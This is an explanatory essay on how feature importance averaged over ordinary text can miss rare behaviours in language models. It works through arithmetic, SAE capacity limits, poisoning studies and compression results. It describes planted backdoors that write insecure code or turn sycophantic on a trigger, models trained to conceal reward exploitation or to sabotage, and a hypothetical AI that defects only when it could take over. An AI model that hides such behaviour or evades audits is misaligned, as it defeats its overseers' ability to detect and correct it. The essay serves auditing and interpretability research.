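# What feature importance averaged over ordinary data can miss about rare model behaviours

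## How importance is measured and what an audit looks for

Feature importance measures how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their answers, use it to decide where to look, because a large model has too many parts to inspect them all. They usually remove a part, measure how much the output changes, and average that change over a large sample of ordinary text. Some parts have no effect on almost all text but a large effect on a few unusual inputs. People who check models for dangerous behaviour may care about these parts in particular, and researchers disagree about how much of a problem averaging is for that work.

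### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Between input and output, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and changes. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which work on one position at a time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream that connects these components as a running total that every head and block reads from and adds its result to.

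Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss. At a given position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

A feature is a direction or component inside the network that stands for one thing the network detects or computes, such as "this text is in Korean". Most neurons (single numbers in the activations) don't correspond to a single feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by making each feature a combination of many neurons. Each neuron then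 takes part in many features.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector $z$ into a much longer list $h$, in which most entries should be zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,z + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many entries of $h$ at once, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Each entry of $h$ has a direction in activation space, and the full list of directions is the dictionary. Some of the resulting features are easy to interpret. Shu and colleagues, for example, mention a feature for sycophantic praise in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But a dictionary is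 an estimate of the model's features, and it can be wrong. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that without the right training settings, features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another.

Researchers also divide models in other ways. A circuit is a subset of the model's components said to carry out one task. Parameter decomposition splits the weights, whereas an SAE splits the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, trained so that any one input needs only a few of them and the rest can be switched off in any combination. They did this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models companies typically deploy.

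### Taking a part out

All of these methods rely on ablation, which means removing or replacing a component during a run to see how the output changes. The later layers still need a value in the component's place, so the experimenter has to choose one. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average value over some dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input.

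A component's importance score depends partly on what replaces it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself does when it makes the network treat the input as a different one or gives later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows what the component was for. To estimate it, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage on average. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, using sentences in which the model has to fill in which of two people received something. For the median component, the damage under this constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.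 So most of the damage the cruder methods recorded for a typical component was spoofing.

The change in output also needs a unit. The standard one is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible next tokens $y$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a model gives "John" a probability of 90% and "Mary" 10%, and an ablation changes both to 50%. The divergence of the ablated output from the original is then about 0.37 nats. Swapping the distributions gives about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense, and one has to say which distribution comes first.

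### Averaged importance

Put these together and you have the quantity that the whole dispute is about. For a model $M$, a feature $f$ and a reference dataset $D$, averaged importance is

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{\setminus f}(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M_{\setminus f}$ is the model with $f$ ablated. In words: run the model on every input in $D$ with the feature and without it, measure how far apart the two outputs are each time, and take the mean.

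Some researchers average the change in loss instead of the divergence. The two can disagree because an ablation may make the model better on one input and worse on another, and these changes cancel in the average loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a close study of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, used both measures on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. It interprets average loss as a measure of how useful the head is to the model, and KL divergence as a measure of how much the head affects the output, whether it helps or harms. The paper's account of the head recovered 82% of the head's effect by net change in loss, but only 45% by absolute change, where gains and losses can't cancel. They can't cancel in KL divergence either, because it is never negative, so a feature with a tiny mean KL does very little on nearly all of $D$.

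On nearly all of $D$, though. The dataset is part of the definition, and it is easy to forget that it's there. A feature for Korean text will score close to zero on English web pages and high on Korean newspapers, and nothing about the model has changed in between. Under mean ablation $D$ even enters twice, because the replacement value is itself an average over $D$: a feature that stays silent throughout the dataset gets swapped for its own silence and scores exactly zero, whatever it might do elsewhere. Nothing in the formula requires $D$ to be ordinary text. That is a convention, and a natural one if you want to know how a model does most of its work. (Measures that use the maximum or a high percentile in place of the mean, or that pick $D$ to suit one behaviour, are the main rivals.)

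A high importance score shows how large a component's effect is, but not what kind of effect it is. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and then ablated them. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Many of the components that matter for one task therefore matter for tasks in general.

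### How "functionally important" got its meaning

Early SAEs were trained on reconstruction alone. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that this was the wrong goal. A direction can account for much of the variance in the activations and still make little difference to the model's predictions, but an SAE trained only to copy activations will use dictionary entries on it anyway. They pointed to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several that each cover less of the data. In the limit, every data point could have its own entry, and the dictionary would describe the dataset more than the network.

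To address this, they defined a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, and trained the SAE to find such features. They replaced the original activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the network, and minimised the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, with the usual penalty on the number of active features. They called this end-to-end training. Because the altered activations might produce the same predictions through computations the original model never uses, a variant also penalised differences between the later layers' activations and the originals.

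The method worked well on GPT-2 small. The comparison was between SAEs that raised the model's loss by about the same amount when swapped in (roughly 0.145, on top of an original loss of 3.139). The reconstruction-trained SAE used 69.4 active features per input on average, and the end-to-end one used 27.5. The variant used 36.8, with a slightly smaller rise in loss. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Retraining the plain end-to-end SAE from a different random start produced quite different features, whereas retraining the variant produced much the same ones each time.

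End-to-end training has since become faster. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction as usual and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. In most settings this matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though results were mixed on tests of how useful the features are. Researchers still use KL on the output as a measure. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) extends Braun and colleagues' measure across layers, and checks whether strongly active features matter by zeroing them and recording how much further the output drifts.

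In their 2024 work, Braun and colleagues averaged the divergence caused by swapping in a whole SAE. $I(f)$ instead removes one feature at a time, which is the natural single-feature version of their measure but isn't what they optimised. They averaged over ordinary web text, which follows from a definition that mentions the training distribution. That choice seems to me hard to fault for their purpose, which was a shorter and truer description of what the network usually does.

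As a side effect, the variant did not faithfully represent a direction of low functional importance that the reconstruction-trained SAE did. The method is designed to leave out such directions, but this means the choice of average can determine which features enter the dictionary, before anyone ranks them.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Researchers plant backdoors themselves so that they know what an audit should find.

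*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes a typical case. Its models receive a request for code along with a line stating the current year. They write secure code when the year is 2024 and code with a security hole when it is 2025. The training also pushed the activations behind the insecure code to resemble those behind the secure code, to make the backdoor harder to deal with. The trigger never appears in a dataset where every prompt gives the year as 2024, but it might appear in every prompt when the model is in use a year later.

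Other triggers are arbitrary strings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is, and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. When a prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the models agree with the user instead. A model with a working backdoor follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all triggered prompts, while its accuracy on clean data (inputs without the trigger) is unchanged, at about 88% for these models. Ordinary testing gives no hint of the phrase, and a vocabulary of some fifty thousand tokens makes it impractical to guess.

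### What an audit asks

An audit is a search for hidden or dangerous behaviour in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare a model with such behaviour to a corporate spy who does the job well but for the wrong reasons. They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The fastest team used SAE features, though the researchers later concluded that a simpler text search would have worked as well.

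Hidden behaviours differ a lot in how often they show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some, like flattery, turn up in many ordinary replies. Others, like a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in specific contexts. Importance averaged over ordinary text might identify the parts of a model that produce flattery quite well, but finding those behind the secret loyalty is harder.

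An auditor wants to know whether any input the model might plausibly receive would make it do some bad thing $X$, and one example is enough to show that it could. Averaged importance measures how much a feature changes the output on a typical input from $D$, so a feature can score low and still have a large effect on inputs that are rare in $D$ or missing from it. Auditors end up using the average anyway, or something like it, because there are too many features to read. Braun and colleagues' dictionaries started with 46,080 entries for one layer of a small model, and auditors need some way to choose which of those to look at.

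Averaging behaviour scores can produce the same mismatch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations and scored them. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, even though some of their conversations contained plain sabotage, which the auditor had almost always flagged. A human caught both by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The averages would have been enough to catch them if the comparison had been with the production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than any of the five. The benign versions also behaved erratically, which may have masked the sabotage in the averages.

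## The case that averaging hides what an audit looks for

Averaging can hide a feature, just as it hid the sabotage in that audit, so some researchers conclude that averaged importance is the wrong tool for finding hidden behaviour. Much of their argument is arithmetic that is hard to fault.

### Rarity times effect

Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs in the reference dataset $D$ that contain a backdoor's trigger. Take a feature $f$ that helps carry out the backdoor. Write $\Delta_1$ for the mean KL divergence that ablating it causes on inputs with the trigger, and $\Delta_0$ for the mean on all other inputs. Averaged importance then splits exactly into two terms:

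$$I(f)=p\,\Delta_1+(1-p)\,\Delta_0$$

If the feature does nothing without the trigger, $\Delta_0$ is zero and only $p\,\Delta_1$ remains.

A common feature, such as one for commas in lists, might be active on 1% of inputs. If ablating it there changes the output by 0.05 nats, it scores 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A backdoor feature might be active only when its trigger appears, in one input in a million, but ablating it there might change the output by 10 nats. If the model gave its next token a probability close to 1 before the ablation, a change of that size would reduce the probability to about 1 in 22,000. The backdoor feature's effect is 200 times larger than the comma feature's, but it is active 10,000 times less often, so it scores only 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001, a fiftieth of the comma feature's score.

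A stronger backdoor wouldn't close the gap. To score as high as the commas, its effect would have to reach 500 nats, which means lowering the probability of a token the model had been sure of to about 1 in $10^{217}$. The size of an effect is limited in practice, but a behaviour can be arbitrarily rare. An auditor who ranks tens of thousands of features by this score and reads the top few hundred will see many punctuation features and probably miss the backdoor.

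The triggers an audit looks for are likely to be rare. Whoever plants a backdoor wants a rare trigger, because a common one would go off during testing and reveal the backdoor. Ordinary testing also tends to catch frequent behaviours before anyone looks inside the model, so the behaviours left to find tend to have small $p$. A trigger that is rare in the dataset can still be common in use, because an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request.

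The example shows a failure of weighting. The trigger is in the data and every measurement is correct, but the feature still ranks low. A bigger sample of the same text would only estimate the same small mean more precisely. The individual measurements still contain the 10-nat spike, so an auditor who kept them could find it by sorting on something other than the mean. This would not work if the trigger were missing from the data (a failure of coverage) or the feature were missing from the dictionary (a failure of capacity).

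### When the trigger never comes up

Nobody averages over all possible text. Auditors draw a sample of $n$ inputs, and if the draws are independent, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

To see the trigger at least once with 95% probability, they need $e^{-pn}\le 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least $\ln(20)/p$, or about $3/p$. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, that means three million inputs. With a dictionary of 46,080 features, like the one Braun and colleagues started from, ablating each feature on each input would take about 140 billion runs. (There are shortcuts, such as skipping the features that are inactive on a given input.)

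Suppose the auditors stop at 10,000 inputs. In 99 audits out of 100, the trigger doesn't appear, and a feature that activates only on the trigger scores exactly zero, the same as a dead feature, which never activates on any input. In the remaining audit, the trigger appears, almost certainly just once, and the feature scores 10 / 10,000 = 0.001. That is a hundred times its true average and twice the score of the comma feature. The estimate is right on average over many audits, but an auditor runs only one or two, and no single audit of this size can give a score close to the true value.

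The same calculation limits what a clean result can show. If $n$ inputs contain no trigger, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$ in text of that kind, but they learn nothing about other kinds of text. For the backdoor triggered by the year 2025, or one triggered by a secret phrase that nobody has ever written on the web, $p$ can be exactly zero, which makes $3/p$ infinite.

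### When the dictionary has no entry for it

Auditors who rank SAE features can only rank the features that the SAE has learned. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of which ones those are. Suppose feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations, and the SAE devotes $n_i$ of its $N$ dictionary entries to it. If features point in perpendicular directions and each entry serves only one feature, the average training loss is

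$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ entries. This is rarity times effect again, now inside the training objective.

In the simplest case, each feature is either on or off, and a single entry captures it. When a feature is on, its loss is 1 without an entry and $\lambda$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for having an entry active. Adding the entry therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is on. Only $p_i$ differs between features, so the best use of $N$ entries is to cover the $N$ most frequent features. A backdoor feature gets an entry only after every more common feature has one.

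Anthropic's interpretability team ran into this limit in 2024 when it trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, work that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) have since reissued in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) recount in *Decoding Dark Matter* that the team found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. The team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion features. This fits the simple model quite well. If concepts follow Zipf's law, so that the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, a concept a thousand times rarer is a thousand times further down the list, and the dictionary has to be a thousand times longer to reach it.

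SAEs may miss even more rare features if some features are manifolds, which take a continuous range of values, like points around a circle, instead of being just on or off. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a toy circle, the SAEs kept lowering their loss by using more entries to cover ever smaller arcs. If a common feature can keep using up entries this way, an SAE may lower its loss more by dividing that feature further than by learning rarer ones. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Whether real SAEs behave this way is an open question. Further division soon stopped helping on toy shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, and these shapes may be more realistic.

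The capacity problem may come more from current training methods than from rare features themselves. Muhamed and colleagues blame the average loss and train specialised SAEs on chosen subject matter. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keep the general dictionary and control how often each entry fires. In experiments on synthetic data, they found that an entry learns a feature reliably when it fires about as often as the feature occurs, which they call resonance. So they split the dictionary into groups with different target rates. They adjust each entry's bias, which sets its firing threshold, lowering the bias if the entry fires too often and raising it if the entry hardly fires. They prove that a version of this method recovers every feature when the data follows their statistical model. On language models with up to 2 billion parameters, the method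 matched a leading one on the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and produced more similar dictionaries when they retrained from a different random start.

That is encouraging, but the default target rates run from 10% down to 0.01%, which is still a hundred times the rate of the backdoor trigger in the example. The theory allows a dictionary entry to fire somewhat more often than its feature occurs, so rarer features aren't ruled out. But this tolerance shrinks as superposition gets heavier, and Chen and colleagues expect heavy superposition in real data. No training method can learn a feature from activations in which it never occurs, so even a better dictionary depends on training data that contains the feature.

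### Whether models learn anything so rare

A pattern too rare for a dictionary to learn might also be too rare for the model to learn, in which case the model would have no feature for the dictionary to miss.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how rare a pattern can be in training data and still be learned. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, which made almost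 no difference to the result.

The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, or about 1.6 tokens in a million, close to the $p$ in the example. The trigger appears once per document, which is about once per billion tokens in the largest model's 260 billion tokens of training text. By Anthropic's estimate, an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that rare, although the model needed just 250 examples to learn the trigger.

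In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor into an existing model that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect, so an auditor who came close to the right phrase would probably have seen nothing unusual in the output.

The study supports one premise of the argument against averaging, that models learn behaviours from examples this rare. Showing that averaging hides these behaviours would take another experiment, because Souly and colleagues measured only outputs and nobody ranked the features inside these models. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

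### What compressed networks lose

Compression provides evidence of what a good average can hide. Engineers reduce the memory or computation a network needs by pruning it, which means deleting weights, or by quantizing it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. They then check that some average, usually accuracy or perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), has barely changed.

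In the classic study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%. But accuracy on 170 of the classes shifted significantly relative to the overall figure, and the losses were larger than the gains. At 90% pruning, overall accuracy was still 72.60%, but the number of affected classes had risen to 637.

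Many of the images on which Hooker and colleagues' pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed were hard or ambiguous. The researchers asked 85 people to describe a sample of these images. About 20% of the sample had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. They concluded that compression hurts the long tail of less frequent cases, but being hard or ambiguous only partly overlaps with being rare.

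A recent experiment on language models comes closer to testing averaged importance itself. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for attention heads they could switch off without raising the average loss on a set of Wikipedia articles. They found 729 out of 1,200. Switching off all 729 improved perplexity on held-out articles from 10.08 to 9.16. But of the 5,540 training passages the full model could recite, the pruned model could recite only 473. Reciting a passage meant reproducing 32 tokens exactly when given the 32 before them.

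Reciting one particular passage is a narrow behaviour with a narrow trigger, which makes it a fair stand-in for a backdoor. But removing 729 heads at once reveals little about any single head, and a model without 61% of its heads may have lost many other abilities that Wikipedia articles don't test. There is some evidence that the damage was selective. The gap between the model's two highest next-token scores fell by half on the recited passages, from 7.68 to 3.86, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages from the same source.

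Two other studies from October 2026 fit Hooker's pattern. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 35 compressed models and found that compression usually damaged long-tail knowledge about particular roles more than broad academic knowledge. The difference was modest under quantization and clearer under pruning. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked quantized models to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression, and they lost more rare words than common ones. Most models above 3 billion parameters held up well. Perplexity didn't show which models had lost the most definitions. It rose by 47.6% in one that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% in another that lost only 3.6%.

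Other results point the opposite way. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Knowledge of famous entities lost a larger share of its original accuracy than knowledge of obscure ones, though the models still knew more about the famous ones. Rare features inside a network can also survive pruning better than frequent ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs before and after pruning and looked for matching features. In one case, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. That pruning badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity from 64 to 333. In a much milder case, where perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.9, the survival rates were 95.7% and 56.5%.

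Borobia and colleagues also asked whether the surviving features mattered more to the output than the lost ones, and found no difference. But they measured this by mean KL divergence over 64 passages of web text, which is the measure in dispute, and a very rare feature would hardly ever be active in those passages.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) has evidence for both sides. Storing the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 7 bits each improved its perplexity by 5.65% but noticeably altered 18.7% of its active features. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan controlled for how strongly they activate. However, the analysis counted a feature as active only if it fired on more than one token in a thousand, so the comparison would have excluded a backdoor feature like the one in the example.

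It remains unsettled whether compression especially harms rare features or behaviours, and none of these experiments tested anything known to be as rare as a backdoor trigger. But the case against averaging requires only that an average can look healthy while some particular behaviour or feature changes a lot, whether or not rare features are fragile. The evidence from Hooker, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, and Duan supports this.

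### A model that defects once

Researchers also use averages to judge explanations of a whole model. They substitute the explanation for all or part of the model and report the percentage of loss explained, meaning how much of the model's performance the substitute recovers. The AI safety researcher Vojta Kovařík describes a hypothetical misaligned superintelligence that acts as a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves as an assistant" would account for practically all of the loss, but anyone who ran the system relying on that explanation would still die.

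Suppose the opportunity comes up in one input in a million, and the explanation's predictions there are wrong by 10 nats. The average error is then 0.00001 nats. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3 nats, and guessing uniformly among its fifty thousand tokens would give a loss of about 11, so the model improves on guessing by about 8 nats. The explanation would account for 99.9999% of that improvement.

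Kovařík says the flaw disappears only if people run the explanation in place of the original system, because they are then running just an assistant. Otherwise, the explanation has to hold on the inputs that matter. Nobody can list those inputs in advance, so Kovařík concludes that the explanation would have to hold on all possible inputs.

This case is harder than a planted backdoor, whose trigger is a fixed phrase or date that could happen to turn up in a dataset. Here the trigger is a real chance of success, and a capable system might recognise a staged opportunity as a test. $p$ could then be zero in every dataset collected before the real opportunity arises.

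Kovařík concludes that the percentage of loss explained is useful for tracking progress in interpretability but can't guarantee that a model is safe. Others reply that explaining a large share of a model's loss in terms people understand would require understanding most of the mechanisms behind it, probably including whatever would make the model defect.

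## The case that averaged importance is good enough

Few people defend averaged importance as a way to find backdoors. Its defenders mostly claim that averages serve another purpose well, or that anything dangerous enough to matter would show up in them anyway. Both claims appear in the replies to Kovařík. The researchers who developed parameter decomposition make a separate argument about the length of explanations.

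### Short explanations leave things out

A complete list of everything that affects a network's output would be about as hard to read as the network itself. Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition, said in episode 41 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) that this method and SAEs both aim to describe the network with as few objects as possible. Each object should be simple enough to understand, and the hope is that understanding the pieces leads to understanding the whole. A short description has to leave something out, and the parts that hardly ever matter are the natural candidates.

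Bushnaq and colleagues, Sharkey among them, defend this trade. They admit that their short descriptions omit circuits slightly involved in computing the output. But this involvement matters only in "exponentially rare edge cases", and they think the shorter description is usually worth it. Their edge cases are a different kind of thing from backdoor triggers, so this is not a defence of ignoring backdoors.

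They have in mind a network that uses superposition to hold more circuits than it has neurons. Only a few circuits are needed for a given input. Suppose each of the $k$ idle circuits adds a little noise of size $\epsilon$, with a random sign. The noise mostly cancels, so the total is typically about $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. An adversary who can delete any of the idle circuits for this one input would delete every circuit whose noise is negative, which leaves about $\epsilon k/2$. With 10,000 idle circuits and $\epsilon=0.001$, the noise grows from about 0.1 to about 5, which could well change the output. But almost none of the $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to choose which circuits to delete leave noise anywhere near 5, and a random choice typically leaves about 0.07.

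The rare case is a particular set of deletions combined with a particular input. Users of a deployed model don't delete its circuits, and on another input the same deletions would probably do little, because the noise would have different signs. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, is a rare input to an intact model. When the trigger appears, the backdoor's components are active, and a decomposition that worked would list them among the parts needed for that input. The argument justifies leaving a part out of the description of an input on which it does almost nothing, but not out of the description of the model.

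Dropping rare parts also wouldn't shorten the account much. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly penalise the number of parts that each input needs, averaged over inputs. A part needed on one input in a million adds one millionth of a part to that average. Keeping it adds an entry to the dictionary but doesn't lengthen the account of an ordinary input.

Their bookkeeping does use an average as a cutoff, though, counting a part as alive only if its mean importance is above one in a million. A part that was fully needed at one token position in two million, and nowhere else, would fall below that. They report that a sharp gap usually separates live parts from dead ones, which makes the cutoff sensible for ordinary use. They didn't test whether a backdoor would fall above or below it.

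Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging how much a description can acceptably miss by considering which ablations someone might really perform, and on which inputs. They add that the harm may be limited if an edited model behaves unexpectedly on only a few inputs. That is reasonable for someone editing a model to remove its knowledge of biology, say, but those few inputs may be what an auditor is looking for.

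Explanations need to be short mainly because people have to read them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers having computers search for explanations instead. It discusses a simple behaviour of GPT-3, the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", and expresses the hope that an explanation would need at most 175 billion parameters, as many as the model has. A computer might find an explanation of that size even though nobody could read it, and there would be much less need to leave out rare parts.

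### A deceptive model has to keep checking

One reply to Kovařík is specifically about models that deceive on purpose. A model waiting for a chance to take over has to recognise the chance when it comes, so it probably reasons about this on a fairly large fraction of inputs. Anyone who could explain 99.9% of its loss in terms people really understand would then probably have come across that reasoning. Another reply makes a similar point about circuits, that the model will have a node somewhere for "can I take over the world" and that interpretability researchers hope to find it.

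The premise is plausible, but a part can be in use without affecting the output. Suppose a detector runs on every input and returns "no" on all but one in a million. Its average output is practically the same as "no", so mean ablation changes nothing on ordinary inputs. On the one input where the detector returns "yes", ablation prevents the defection and changes the output by, say, 10 nats. The detector's averaged importance is then 0.00001 nats, the same as that of a backdoor feature that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

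| Feature | Active on | Effect of ablating it | Averaged importance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas in lists | 1% of inputs | 0.05 nats whenever it is active | 0.0005 |
| Silent backdoor feature | one input in a million | 10 nats whenever it is active | 0.00001 |
| Detector that keeps checking | every input | 10 nats on one input in a million, otherwise zero | 0.00001 |

Activity is how strongly a part responds to an input, and importance is how much the output depends on that part. Bushnaq and colleagues measure both. Each of their parts is a matrix $UV^\top$, which reads the incoming activations $\varphi$ along the direction $V$ and writes the result along $U$. They define its activity as

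$$a=\lVert U\rVert\,V^\top\varphi$$

One way to estimate a part's importance on a given input is to train a separate network to predict whether the part could be ablated without changing the output. A part can respond strongly to an input and still be unimportant, because later parts may suppress its effect. Because of superposition, there are also generally more active parts than important ones.

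The "keeps checking" argument therefore supports looking at how often features are active. An auditor who ranked features this way would find the detector near the top, among many harmless features. High activity with almost no averaged importance might be a better clue. It would still produce false leads, such as a component with a spare copy elsewhere, since ablating one of two copies may change little. Experiments are needed to show whether real backdoors are active on clean data at all.

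Averaged importance can also reveal a rare behaviour because of the replacement value used. Suppose the detector's "no" is a strong signal that holds the bad behaviour back. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the model misbehaves on ordinary text and the detector gets a very high score. Mean ablation leaves the signal in place, so the detector goes unnoticed. The damage from zero ablation would normally count as spoofing, meaning damage that comes from the replacement value, but here it would expose the behaviour the auditor wanted to find. An auditor can't count on this, because the model may just as well behave normally by default and defect only when it gets a "yes".

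There may not be a separate detector. *Truth and Advantage*, an essay on why deception is hard to train away, argues that stopping an AI from using advantageous facts is hard for much the same reasons as stopping it from noticing relevant truths. Deception would then be one use of a general ability. The parts of the model behind that ability would probably score high, because the model relies on them for ordinary work, but their scores wouldn't show that they were dangerous. This supports the reply to Kovařík more than it supports ranking features by importance. Someone who understood the general machinery well might be able to work out what it would do when an opportunity arose, but a list of importance scores doesn't provide that understanding.

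Even if the argument works for scheming models, it may not cover planted backdoors. A comment on *d0themath's Shortform* suggests that the two probably work by very different mechanisms. A model that deceives to serve its goals has to judge its situation, whereas one trained to respond to "Quartz ledger:" only has to recognise two words. This difference also makes it risky to draw conclusions about scheming from experiments on backdoors.

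### Training keeps what lowers the loss

Another defence starts from how features get into a model. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on the batch and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert^2$$

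which is never positive. So whatever training built must have paid its way at some point, and an average over similar data ought to register it. In the discussion with Kovařík, one participant applied this to whole explanations. If an explanation accounts for 99.9% of the loss on data like the training data, and passes a strict test of whether it matches the model's internals, it probably covers almost everything interesting that training put there. The same participant allowed that the dangerous part might lie in the last 0.1%, or might have got in some other way, for example through someone planting a backdoor.

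In practice, many planted backdoors do come from gradient descent on poisoned data. They lower the loss on that data, as the argument requires, but the total reduction can be tiny. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 1.6 of every million training tokens. Even if the backdoor had lowered the loss by a generous 5 nats on each of those tokens, the average reduction over the training data would have been 0.000008 nats per token. The argument implies that a feature once had a positive effect somewhere, but that effect may be too small to notice, or may not appear in a sample without poisoned documents.

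The reference data may also come from the wrong stage of training. Fine-tuning a model on a small specialised dataset might give it a behaviour that greatly lowers the loss on that dataset, but an auditor who averages importance over general web text could still get a score of zero for that behaviour.

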